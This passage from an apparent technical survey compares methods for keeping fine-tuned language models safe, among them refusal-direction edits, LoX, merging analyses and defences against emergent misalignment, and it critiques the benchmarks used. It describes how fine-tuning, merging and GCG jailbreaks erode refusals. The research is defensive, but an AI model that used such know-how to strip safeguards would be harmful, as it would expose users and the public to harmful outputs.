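The method uses entropy to choose r, the number of directions it keeps. If direction i accounts for a share pᵢ of the outputs' squared length, it contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ to the total entropy, and the method keeps enough directions to exceed a set fraction of that total. This rule protects directions that play only a small part in refusals. With shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, for example, the first direction contributes only 24% of the entropy, so a threshold of 80% keeps all three directions, whereas 80% of the squared length would need only one.

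The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each cell shows the share of AdvBench prompts the model refused (higher is safer), followed by its task performance. Task performance is accuracy for the first two tasks and similarity to reference answers for the third.

| Task | No repair | RESTA | Lisa | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, LoRA | 4 / 86 | 51 / 69 | 96 / 80 | 100 / 85 |
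| Question topics, LoRA | 4 / 63 | 33 / 25 | 89 / 45 | 100 / 64 |
| Medical questions, all weights | 11 / 44 | 91 / 18 | 94 / 21 | 99 / 42 |

RESTA did much better on Qwen2.5-7B, where the model refused 99% of the prompts after fine-tuning on the news task, with no loss of accuracy. Its poor results on Llama may therefore come from adding the vector at an unsuitable strength as well as from not filtering it.

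Zhou and colleagues conclude that the safety subspace is separate from the model's general abilities. Their best evidence comes from fine-tuning Llama on a jailbreak dataset to make it safer. This raised its refusal rate on AdvBench prompts from 87% to 98%, but lowered its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 68.3 to 20.0. Adding only the filtered part of the change to the original model gave the same 98% refusal rate and a reasoning score of 68.5.

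This shows that the filter removed the changes that damaged reasoning. The remaining directions may also affect more than safety, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that the leading alignment directions also carry other learning. Zhou and colleagues take their directions from activations on harmful prompts instead of the alignment vector, so the two teams may have studied different subspaces. Part of the benefit could also come from adding a smaller change, which a control with random directions would test.

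### Selecting which weight changes to keep

A developer can also repair a model by discarding some of the weight changes made during fine-tuning. Safe Delta, which Lu, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, selects which changes to keep. Roughly, such a method estimates how much each change helps the task and how much it harms safety, then keeps the most useful changes whose total harm stays within a limit.

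Selecting which changes to keep works better than shrinking the whole displacement when a few changes cause a much larger share of the safety damage than of the task improvement. Suppose one change supplies 40% of the improvement and 98% of the damage. Dropping it keeps 60% of the improvement with 2% of the damage. To reduce the damage that much by shrinking everything, the developer could keep only 14% of the displacement and about 26% of the improvement. If every change has the same ratio of benefit to harm, shrinking works better. Dropping half the changes halves both the damage and the improvement, while shrinking them all to 70% of their size roughly halves the damage and keeps 91% of the improvement.

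*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2024) removes the weight changes it identifies as unsafe, then adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. For example, suppose the task needs the sum of two weights to rise by 2, fine-tuning has raised each by 1, and refusals depend only on the first. Removing the first change leaves the sum 1 too low, but increasing the second change to 2 restores it without affecting refusals.

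### SPECTRA: strengthening the refusal signal

SPECTRA needs neither a safety vector nor harmful fine-tuning. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, start from the finding that a single direction in a model's activations can control whether it refuses. The method works as follows:

1. In the aligned model, subtract the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Repeat this at different layers and positions, and choose the direction r whose removal best stops refusals and whose addition best triggers them.
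2. Run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model, find the main output directions of a weight matrix W on those prompts, and build the projector Π onto them.
3. Replace W with W′ = W + αrrᵀΠW.

If the layer used to output h, it now outputs

h′ = h + α(rᵀΠh)r.

The edit therefore amplifies the layer's existing output along the refusal direction r. Suppose r is (1, 0), α is 0.5 and Π keeps everything. An output of (2, 1) on a harmful prompt becomes (3, 1), while an output of (0, 1) on a harmless prompt stays the same. The edit would do nothing if fine-tuning had completely removed the output along r, and it would make the model less likely to refuse if fine-tuning had reversed that output.

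The team edited five publicly available models, each fine-tuned for one field. The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after the edit. GCG is an attack that uses gradients to search for text that stops the model from refusing.

| Model | Plain requests | GCG | Harmful requests in the model's field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama-2, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
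| Llama-2, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

Four of the five models still refused nearly all plain requests before the edit, so only the Gemma finance model could be used to test whether the edit repairs badly damaged refusals. The edit worked well on that model, though its accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions fell from 91% to 86%. The other results mostly concern resistance to jailbreaks and to specialised requests. In the Llama finance model, two of the other attacks worked exactly as often after the edit as before.

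The refusal rate on harmless requests changed by −0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, while SafeMERGE, which merges selected layers of the fine-tuned model, raised it by an average of 15 points. Chhabra and colleagues tuned α and the rank of Π separately for each model, so fixed settings might give weaker results.

SPECTRA's repair compensates for a weakened refusal signal without reversing the weight changes that weakened it. In the medical Llama model, the layer it edits wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction than the same layer did in the aligned model. Almost none of this loss came from changes to the layer's own weights, so it must have come from earlier layers. Projections have the same problem, because a layer's input can shift even if its own weights stay fixed.

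### LoX: strengthening safety before fine-tuning

All of these repairs depend on someone wanting to repair the model. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, change the aligned model before anyone fine-tunes it, so their method could also protect weights that a developer releases publicly. LoX extends the leading part of the alignment vector:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW_align + αP_k ΔW_align,

where P_k keeps the k output directions with the largest singular values. To choose k, the team looked for the smallest number of pieces of the alignment vector that, added to the base model, made it about as safe as the aligned model. For their main Llama-2-7B model, six pieces per matrix were enough. With α = 1.25, these become 2.25 times as strong.

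LoX is meant to give the model a safety margin. Suppose the model refuses when some quantity is above 1, and alignment has raised this quantity from 0 to 1.2. Fine-tuning that lowers it by 0.5 brings it to 0.7, and the model stops refusing. If LoX first raises the quantity to 2.7, the same fine-tuning leaves it at 2.2, and the model still refuses. An attacker can use up this margin with more training.

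#### A ratio for lost safety

To measure what fine-tuning does to the leading directions, the team compared the share of the weight change that lies in them before and after:

R_align = ‖P_k ΔW_align‖ / ‖ΔW_align‖

R_ft = ‖P_k(ΔW_align + ΔW_ft)‖ / ‖ΔW_align + ΔW_ft‖

Four versions of Llama-2-7B were aligned on different amounts of preference data, then each was fine-tuned on GSM8K. The ratio R_ft/R_align was below 1 in every case, and the versions with lower ratios generally lost more safety.

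This ratio can fall even when fine-tuning hasn't damaged the leading directions. Suppose ΔW_align is 3M₁ + M₂, using the matrices from the earlier 2×2 example, and k is 1. R_align is then 3/√10, or about 0.95. If fine-tuning adds 3M₂, the leading piece doesn't change, but R_ft drops to 3/5 and the ratio to 0.63. LoX also raises R_ft automatically, because it makes the leading piece longer. In the example, R_ft rises from 0.60 to 0.86 whether or not the model refuses more often. The ratio is therefore weak evidence for the team's explanation of why LoX works.

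#### Attack success rates after fine-tuning

The direct results are stronger. The team fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B model aligned on the most data, with and without LoX. SafeInst, shown for comparison, mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data, so it works only if whoever fine-tunes the model cooperates. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX | SafeInst |
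|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpaca | 32 | 9 | 4 |
| Dolly | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Examples written to make the model obey | 84.3 | 42.3 | 14 |
| 100 harmful examples | 63 | 9 | 57 |

With LoX, GSM8K accuracy fell only from 37.1% to 36.5%. LoX protected less well under longer training at higher learning rates. For the most helpful model from each set of Dolly runs, the attack success rate was 60% without LoX and 33% with it. At the highest learning rate on GSM8K, LoX gave no benefit.

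Results also varied with the original alignment. In a Llama-2 model aligned on about a third as much data, LoX raised the attack success rate from 69.3% to 81.3% after fine-tuning on the examples written to make the model obey. In two versions of Mistral-7B, LoX lowered the rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca by only three points, to 77% in one and 66% in the other. One of these versions produced nonsense at α = 1.25, so the team reduced α to 0.5.

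Extending the whole alignment vector made models break down sooner than extending only its leading part. Hu and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they pushed a model past its instruction-tuned weights. The model followed instructions 75.4% of the time when they multiplied the whole vector by 1.1, and 10.3% of the time when they doubled it.

LoX needs the leading directions, which Perin and colleagues call the safety subspace, to affect refusals, but it can work even if those directions also carry general learning. The alignment vectors also differ from those that Ponkshe and colleagues studied. Perin and colleagues aligned a base model directly on preferences about helpful and harmless answers, so their vector may reflect more safety training than the vector of a commercial model also trained to follow many kinds of instructions. LoX might be less effective, or do more damage, on a commercial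 model of this kind.

### When merging harms safety

Merging safe models can also produce an unsafe one. Suppose that two fine-tuned models have each moved by 0.6 in the same sharp direction and that refusals fail at 1. Both models refuse harmful requests, but adding both task vectors to the aligned model moves it by 1.2, and it stops refusing. If the loss is quadratic, the damage is four times that of either model alone. Averaging the two models would keep the movement at 0.6. If they had moved in opposite directions, the movements would cancel.

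Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured how far real merges depart from simple addition. A language model gives every possible next word a score before turning the scores into probabilities. If the two task vectors don't interact, the scores should satisfy

merged score = score with vector 1 + score with vector 2 − score with neither.

The team compared the merged model's actual probabilities with this prediction and divided the difference by how far the merged model had moved from the starting model. They also scaled the task vectors to equal length so that longer ones wouldn't appear to interact more.

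In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a programming vector interacted more with a safety vector than with a mathematics vector, by 6.0 percentage points on programming prompts and 7.6 on general instructions. On mathematics problems, the difference was only 0.1 points. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the three differences grew to 9.5, 10.6 and 2.0 points, respectively.

The format of the prompt mattered as much as its subject. On one set of public programming prompts, the gap was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 when the team put the same prompts into the template used in fine-tuning, and rose to 12.5 in a chat template that the models had not trained on. A developer who tests a merged model only in its training format could therefore miss an interaction that appears in another format. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing merges on unformatted prompts like those users will send.

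Interaction between two vectors doesn't necessarily mean that merging them does harm. The measure covers only the first word of each answer, and the team didn't test whether the merged models complied with harmful requests. Two vectors trained on the same task with different random seeds interacted more than the programming and safety vectors did, although their training goals didn't conflict.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, directly tested how aligned models respond to harmful requests after being merged with vectors for useful skills or vectors from models whose refusals had been deliberately removed. The effect on safety depended on both the skill and the aligned model. Strongly aligned models could be merged with a mathematics vector without answering more harmful requests, while a weakly aligned one became less safe with either kind of vector. The merging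 method made little difference.

Fixed lists of harmful prompts also gave misleading results for the merged models. Some models that looked equally safe on these lists differed greatly when Ma and colleagues used attacks that adapt to the model. The aligned model often already had the weakness before the merge, so the only way to tell what the merge changed is to compare the aligned and merged models under the same attack.

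## Comparing the methods by safety and task performance together

Setting the displacement to zero keeps every refusal, but it restores the original aligned model, which has not learned the task. Any penalty, projection or merge approaches this result if it is strong enough, so a low attack success rate (ASR) means little without a task score from the same model.

### How to read a safety-against-task curve

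Most methods have a strength setting, such as the weight of a penalty or the share of weights to freeze. Each strength gives one model, which a developer can plot with task accuracy on the horizontal axis and ASR on the vertical axis. The points form a curve from the aligned model, at full strength, to the ordinary fine-tuned model, at zero strength. With a good method, the curve stays low until far to the right, because lowering the strength yields most of the task accuracy before the models start complying with harmful requests.

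One model is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. In WSR-Tune's tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing 30% of the coefficients gave an ASR of 8.1% and a GSM8K accuracy of 40.4%, while freezing 50% gave 5.1% and 37.8%. Neither model is clearly better, so the choice depends on how much harm the developer will accept. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest setting that limit in advance, at the aligned model's own harmfulness, and then finding which method reaches the highest accuracy without exceeding it.

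The methods should also be compared with a simple baseline, which shrinks the whole displacement after training and needs no safety data. Shrinking it by increasing amounts gives a curve of safety against task performance that ends at the aligned model. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it does better than this curve, but neither of the two broad comparisons below includes the baseline.

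### The WSR-Tune comparison

Kim and colleagues compared their method, WSR-Tune, with most of the defences described so far. They also included SafeInstr, which here adds safety examples equal to a tenth of the task data, and SEAL, which trains on the 80% of task examples that conflict least with safety. Each cell gives the ASR, averaged over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak, followed by accuracy on GSM8K, both in percent.

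| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training all weights** | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8 / 41.2 | 3.6 / 67.3 | 5.4 / 69.8 |
| SafeInstr | 13.6 / 38.4 | 6.7 / 67.7 | 8.5 / 70.9 |
| SEAL | 12.8 / 38.9 | 4.3 / 70.1 | 5.2 / 68.3 |
| RESTA | 10.6 / 36.9 | 1.8 / 66.9 | 4.6 / 57.9 |
| Safe Delta | 5.6 / 19.8 | 3.8 / 66.9 | 4.5 / 64.4 |
| SN-Tune | 27.2 / 39.0 | 37.6 / 69.5 | 36.9 / 74.4 |
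| WSR-Tune | 6.9 / 39.0 | 2.7 / 70.8 | 5.0 / 70.8 |
| **LoRA** | | | |
| Ordinary LoRA | 25.9 / 36.2 | 3.1 / 71.2 | 12.9 / 70.7 |
| AsFT | 5.3 / 19.7 | 3.7 / 71.6 | 4.8 / 36.6 |
| Lisa | 10.0 / 14.4 | 4.2 / 70.9 | 3.0 / 65.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 8.3 / 31.1 | 3.2 / 73.7 | 4.9 / 69.3 |
| SaLoRA | 30.8 / 38.7 | 4.4 / 70.7 | 11.3 / 68.2 |
| WSR-Tune for LoRA | 7.4 / 33.5 | 3.0 / 73.5 | 5.2 / 70.8 |

AsFT and Safe Delta have the lowest ASR on Llama, but their accuracy suggests that they prevented nearly all learning. Of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, the AsFT model solved 260 (19.7%) and the Safe Delta model 261 (19.8%). The table has no row for the aligned model, but other teams measured its accuracy on this benchmark at 13.8% and 20%. On the 13-billion-weight Llama-2, the AsFT and Safe Delta models both solved 375 problems. AsFT constrains training and Safe Delta edits the weights afterwards,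 so the simplest explanation for such similar results is that both methods produced models close to the aligned model.

WSR-Tune cut the ASR by two thirds and lowered accuracy by about two points. It was safer and slightly more accurate than SafeInstr, SEAL and RESTA, and much safer than SN-Tune at the same accuracy.

The ranking changes on Qwen and Gemma. AsFT had one of the highest accuracies on Qwen but by far the lowest on Gemma. RESTA was the safest method on Qwen but lowered accuracy by 12 points on Gemma. SafeInstr helped on Llama but did harm on Qwen and Gemma. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights had left Qwen and Gemma with ASRs of only 3.6% and 5.4%, so there was little damage to prevent. Apart from SN-Tune, every method had an ASR between 1.8% and 6.7% on Qwen. Relabelling WSR-Tune's coefficients had changed its ASR by 1.5 points on Llama, so many of the differences on Qwen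 could be noise.

The results also depend on the task. On news classification, AsFT reduced Llama's ASR to 4.1% with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 14.5% and 94.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. On science questions, SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the training data and uses no weight-space geometry, tied with WSR-Tune at about 11% ASR and 58.5% accuracy.

Kim and colleagues summarise each method with one number, the fall in ASR plus the change in accuracy. This gives a point of each equal weight, though a company building a tutor for children might care more about safety. A method can also score higher when the baseline is less safe, because ASR has further to fall. The LoRA version of WSR-Tune scored 39.1 on a model built from the Llama-3.1-8B base, mainly because ordinary LoRA had left that model with an ASR of 47.5%.

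The comparison has other weaknesses. Kim and colleagues tested their own method and used one random seed. They describe the learning rates as chosen for each method, but the appendix lists a single rate for all the LoRA methods on this task. They also ran each competing method at only one strength, so the table doesn't show how safety and task performance change with strength. In the AsFT paper's tests, the model learned mathematics slightly better with AsFT than with ordinary LoRA, so a lower strength or a different learning rate might have improved AsFT's poor result here. Kim and colleagues' version of SN-Tune may also differ from the published one.

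The main scores are based on counting refusals by keyword. Rescoring the Llama answers with a judge model raised WSR-Tune's ASR only from 6.9% to 7.4%, but it reduced SafeInstr's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning from 7.2 points to 2.4. Changing the safety dataset had a larger effect on AsFT, raising its ASR from 5.3% to 19.9%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning, while its accuracy stayed near 21%.

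### A comparison that includes the aligned model

Entesari and Fazlyab do report the aligned model's scores. They gave three models extra safety training and then fine-tuned them with LoRA on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K, averaged over three runs. They used a classifier to identify harmful answers.

| Model | Harmful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
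| As released | 43.0% | 28.0% |
| After extra safety training | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SaLoRA | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Lisa | 53.2% | 29.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 35.8% | 13.5% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Chance constraint | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Safe LoRA and AsFT kept harm at the level of the aligned model before fine-tuning, but their models solved no more problems than that model did. This supports interpreting AsFT's results in the WSR-Tune comparison the same way. SafeGrad kept most of the task improvement from fine-tuning and prevented about half of the added harm.

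The last row is Entesari and Fazlyab's own method. It aims to limit the share of safety examples whose loss rises by more than a threshold τ, here 0.1, to 5%. Because a count has no useful gradient, the method limits a stand-in for it:

average of max(1 + β(rise in loss − τ), 0) ≤ 0.05.

At each step, the method makes the smallest change to the task gradient that respects an estimate of this limit. With the team's setting of β = 10, the expression simplifies to ten times the rise in loss, or zero if the loss has fallen. The average rise, counting falls as zero, must then stay below 0.005. The paper argues against controlling averages, but this is a very strict limit on one, which may explain why the model learned so little. Its accuracy rose from 17.0% to 26.7%, no better than that of the model as released, and varied by 11 points between runs.

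The safety training was also a poor reference point for the other models. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of harmful answers from 55.3% to 78.6%, so a method that kept the model as safe as it was after this training would still leave it answering most harmful requests.

Easy tasks make it hard to see how much a constraint limits learning. On film-review sentiment, the safety-trained Qwen3.5-4B scored 94.0% before any fine-tuning and 95.2% after fine-tuning with AsFT. Many of the defences in this literature report their best results on this task, where a model that learned nothing would have scored almost as high.

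### Choosing models by capability first

Developers normally choose training settings based on task performance and then check safety, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues designed their study to follow that order. They note that the Safe LoRA and SaLoRA papers used different layers, ranks, learning rates, prompts and judges, which makes the two methods' published results hard to compare.

They fine-tuned four models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on five harmless datasets. Four of the datasets have answers that a program can check: school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions with worked reasoning, multiple-choice science (ARC) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). The fifth is Alpaca. For each pair of model and dataset, they tried two LoRA ranks and two choices of layers, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. This produced 400 models with ordinary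 LoRA alone.

Every model was tested for accuracy, safety on 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections, and perplexity, which is high when text is incoherent. Llama Guard 3 judged whether answers were harmful, and another judge decided whether the model had complied.

Several common conclusions changed:

- **Longer training could be safer.** Harmfulness generally rose in the first two passes and then fell, while accuracy kept rising. The models that a developer would choose usually came from the last pass. By then, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe on average as before fine-tuning. Only the smallest Llama was less safe.
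- **Some apparent harm was lost ability.** Qwen3-4B trained on ARC, whose single-letter answers Llama Guard often mistook for harm, had a harmfulness rate of 48.7%.
- **The prompts could reverse the result.** After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one prompt collection and less safe on another.
- **Compliance and harm diverged.** Models complied more often than they gave harmful answers. In the smallest Llama trained on Alpaca, compliance rose during training while harmfulness fell.

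Safe LoRA, which projects some LoRA updates after training, is the only defence the team tested. The table gives the rate of harmful answers, then accuracy, both in percent. The LoRA column shows the most accurate model from all the settings.

| Model and task | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.1 / 45.9 | 6.9 / 68.5 | 3.2 / 67.8 | 2.5 / 49.7 |
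| Llama-3.1-8B, science reasoning | 5.1 / 48.1 | 3.6 / 74.1 | 6.7 / 69.9 | 3.3 / 67.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 27.0 / 57.7 | 8.5 / 72.8 | 6.9 / 79.1 | 6.6 / 78.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 27.0 / 78.2 | 48.7 / 86.9 | 5.8 / 85.9 | 4.5 / 84.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, science reasoning | 6.8 / 23.7 | 5.7 / 77.7 | 9.7 / 75.9 | 6.6 / 67.8 |

In the top row, one Safe LoRA model more than halved the harm and kept nearly all the mathematics it had learned, while another was barely safer than the first and had lost most of what it learned. Depending on which model a paper reported, Safe LoRA would seem to reduce task performance a lot or hardly at all.

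The fairest comparison is between the most accurate model from each method, because choosing the least harmful of many models lowers the harm score by selection alone. In this comparison, Safe LoRA was less harmful in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and checkable task, once by only 0.02 points. In the other five, it was more harmful and less accurate, though sometimes by very little. The large drop in harm score for Qwen3-4B on multiple choice is at least partly because Safe LoRA restored coherent answers, which Llama Guard could then judge properly.

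### How much careful settings can do

Learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used for each update) can affect safety as much as a specialised defence. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass through Alpaca with eight combinations of the two. The share of fully harmful answers ranged from 15.8%, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64, to 46.4%, with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 16. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) likewise found that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005, and suggested a lower rate as a simple precaution.

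Results on training length conflict. Qi and colleagues saw harmfulness fall slightly with more passes through the data, while *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites another team that saw it rise, and observes that most experiments run once with fixed settings. The learning rate may account for some of the conflict. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that extra passes didn't help at a high rate, but that at a lower one they cut the ASR from 15.6% to 8.6%. (A different Kim led the WSR-Tune paper.)

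This team argues that poor settings cause much of the damage from harmless data. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches combined into each update, and trained for longer when the settings slowed learning. They also tested a moving average of the weights:

θ_avg ← η θ_avg + (1 − η) θ_t,

where θ_t is the weights after step t. The average starts at the aligned weights, and η sets how much of the old average to keep. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each cell gives the ASR by keyword, then the MT-Bench score out of 10.

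| Method | Dolly | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 16.0% / 4.46 | 18.5% / 4.98 |
| Best settings found | 4.6% / 4.89 | 8.1% / 4.67 |
| Penalty on distance | 14.4% / 3.81 | 18.5% / 4.13 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 4.8% / 4.30 | 9.8% / 4.97 |
| A-GEM | 0.6% / 3.81 | 2.3% / 4.16 |
| Weight averaging | 2.7% / 4.33 | 3.1% / 5.38 |

Better settings did about as well as adding safety data. They also helped two other models trained on Dolly, though not as fully. In Qwen2.5-3B, the ASR fell from 63.5% to 13.3%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved less. The tuned Llama also gave acceptable answers to fewer harmless prompts (74.8% instead of 80.5%).

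The team attributes the success of weight averaging to keeping the original aligned weights in the average, but their share shrinks quickly. With η = 0.25, the value that gave the best balance, their share after t steps is 0.25ᵗ, which is less than one in a million after ten steps. The average is then almost identical to the latest weights. If training instead continues from the averaged weights, this is roughly equivalent to lowering the learning rate by a quarter. Neither version seems strong enough to cut the ASR from 16.0% to 2.7%, so the implementation or the other settings probably differed from the description.

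MT-Bench is also a weak test of whether these models learned anything. Hsu and colleagues scored the original chat model at 6.31, above every model in the table, though they used a different judge. If the scores are roughly comparable, fine-tuning made the model worse on this test, and a method that blocked learning could score well on both safety and MT-Bench. The paper also gives two scores for ordinary training on Dolly, 3.88 and 4.46, and several of the differences between methods are smaller than that gap.

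The choice of data can matter more than settings or defences. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, left the ASR at 0.0%. ORCA resembled a public safety dataset slightly more than Dolly or Alpaca did, but the similarity was so low that the team doubts it explains the result. Chen and colleagues' theory of the trade-off also identifies similarity between datasets as a factor.

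### What geometry adds to careful settings

WSR-Tune's baseline on Llama used a learning rate of 0.00005, which *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* treats as high. Some of WSR-Tune's advantage might therefore disappear against a baseline with a lower learning rate. A direct test would be to train the ordinary model at many learning rates, plot the resulting curve, and check whether WSR-Tune's points lie below it. The WSR-Tune paper doesn't include this test.

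The freeze helped at the same learning rate. But for harmless data, there is little evidence that a geometric method beats a well-tuned ordinary run followed by a safety test. The ordinary run is also simpler, although finding good settings takes many trials.

The distance between the aligned and fine-tuned weights is a partial explanation. The 2025 team found that ASR rose with this distance across its runs. The safety-basin measurements showed that distance doesn't predict safety across different datasets, but runs on similar data probably move the weights in similar directions, so moving further does more damage to safety.

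Careful training settings protect less well when the data are harmful. Entesari and Fazlyab used a learning rate of only 0.00001, but harmful answers still rose from 35.0% to 63.7% after 20 passes through data that were half harmful. A low rate slows the model's shift towards compliance, but complying still lowers the training loss. GuardSpace kept unsafe answers below 4% when a fifth of the data were harmful. The case for geometric methods is strongest here, although it rests on results from different models and judges.

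Kim, Kwak and colleagues did stop one attack by changing only the training settings. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on ten examples written to make it obey unconditionally gave an ASR of 45.8% with ordinary settings and 0% with the best ones. The best settings train the model more gently, so with so few examples it may not have learned them.

### Defences against emergent misalignment

Training a model on bad examples from a narrow domain can cause broad misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment. A refusal test can miss this misbehaviour because it appears in answers to harmless questions.

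Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defences that a company could apply during a customer's fine-tuning job. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on flawed code and on subtly bad legal, medical and security advice, about 5,400 examples of each. The defences were:

- a KL penalty that keeps the model's outputs on the customer's data close to the original model's
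- LDIFS, which penalises changes in activations at every fifth layer
- persona vectors, which push the activations towards an "evil" direction during training, so that the weights have less reason to learn it, and are removed afterwards
- inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is malicious and drops the instruction afterwards
- interleaving, which adds 5% ordinary instruction data, chosen at random or selected because misaligned models find the answers much less likely than the aligned model does.

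The team also trained the model on two harmless tasks that were new to it: algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, and questions in Faroese. The table gives percentages, with averages calculated from the paper's individual results. Broad misalignment is measured on questions unrelated to the training data, and narrow misalignment on questions like those in it.

| Method | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Swapped operators | Faroese |
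|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Persona vectors | 0.8 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 43.0 |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 |

The KL penalty nearly eliminated broad misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the swapped operators. It is computed on the customer's own data, so it discourages the model from learning any task that needs answers unlike the original model's. SafeGrad and similar methods compute the KL divergence on safety prompts, which should interfere less with the task. The complete failure to learn the operators is still surprising, because a penalty of strength 0.1 should in theory let the trained model give the right answer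 about 91% of the time, even if the original model is certain of a wrong one. The team may have scaled the penalty in a way that made it stronger, or the model may have needed longer to learn.

LDIFS had almost no effect at any strength, so penalising activation changes in general is not enough. The study did not test projections. In Nadaf's experiments, described earlier, removing a persona subspace from the activations eliminated emergent misalignment, while removing it from the gradient had no effect.

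Kaczér and colleagues count narrow misalignment as a success because it shows that a defence still lets the model learn from the training data. A company that doesn't want its customers to train models on bad medical advice would disagree, and might prefer the KL penalty. The KL penalty also produced fewer incoherent answers to unrelated questions, 1.3% compared with 13.4% for selected interleaving, the team's own method.

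The methods' effects on task performance were different under reinforcement learning. Training Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K this way raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With KL penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, accuracy was 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%, so the strongest penalty left the model worse than before training. A persona vector at the strength used in the main tests cut accuracy to 38.3%, while interleaving 5% ordinary data gave 91.3%. The team didn't measure misalignment in these runs, so the results cover only task performance.

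Interleaving was less effective in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, where ordinary fine-tuning produced broad misalignment in 30.3% of answers. Selected interleaving reduced this to 4.5%, the KL penalty to 2.8% and persona vectors to 0.6%. Persona vectors also cut narrow misalignment from 44.4% to 13.1%, so the method that reduced broad misalignment most again interfered most with learning the narrow task.
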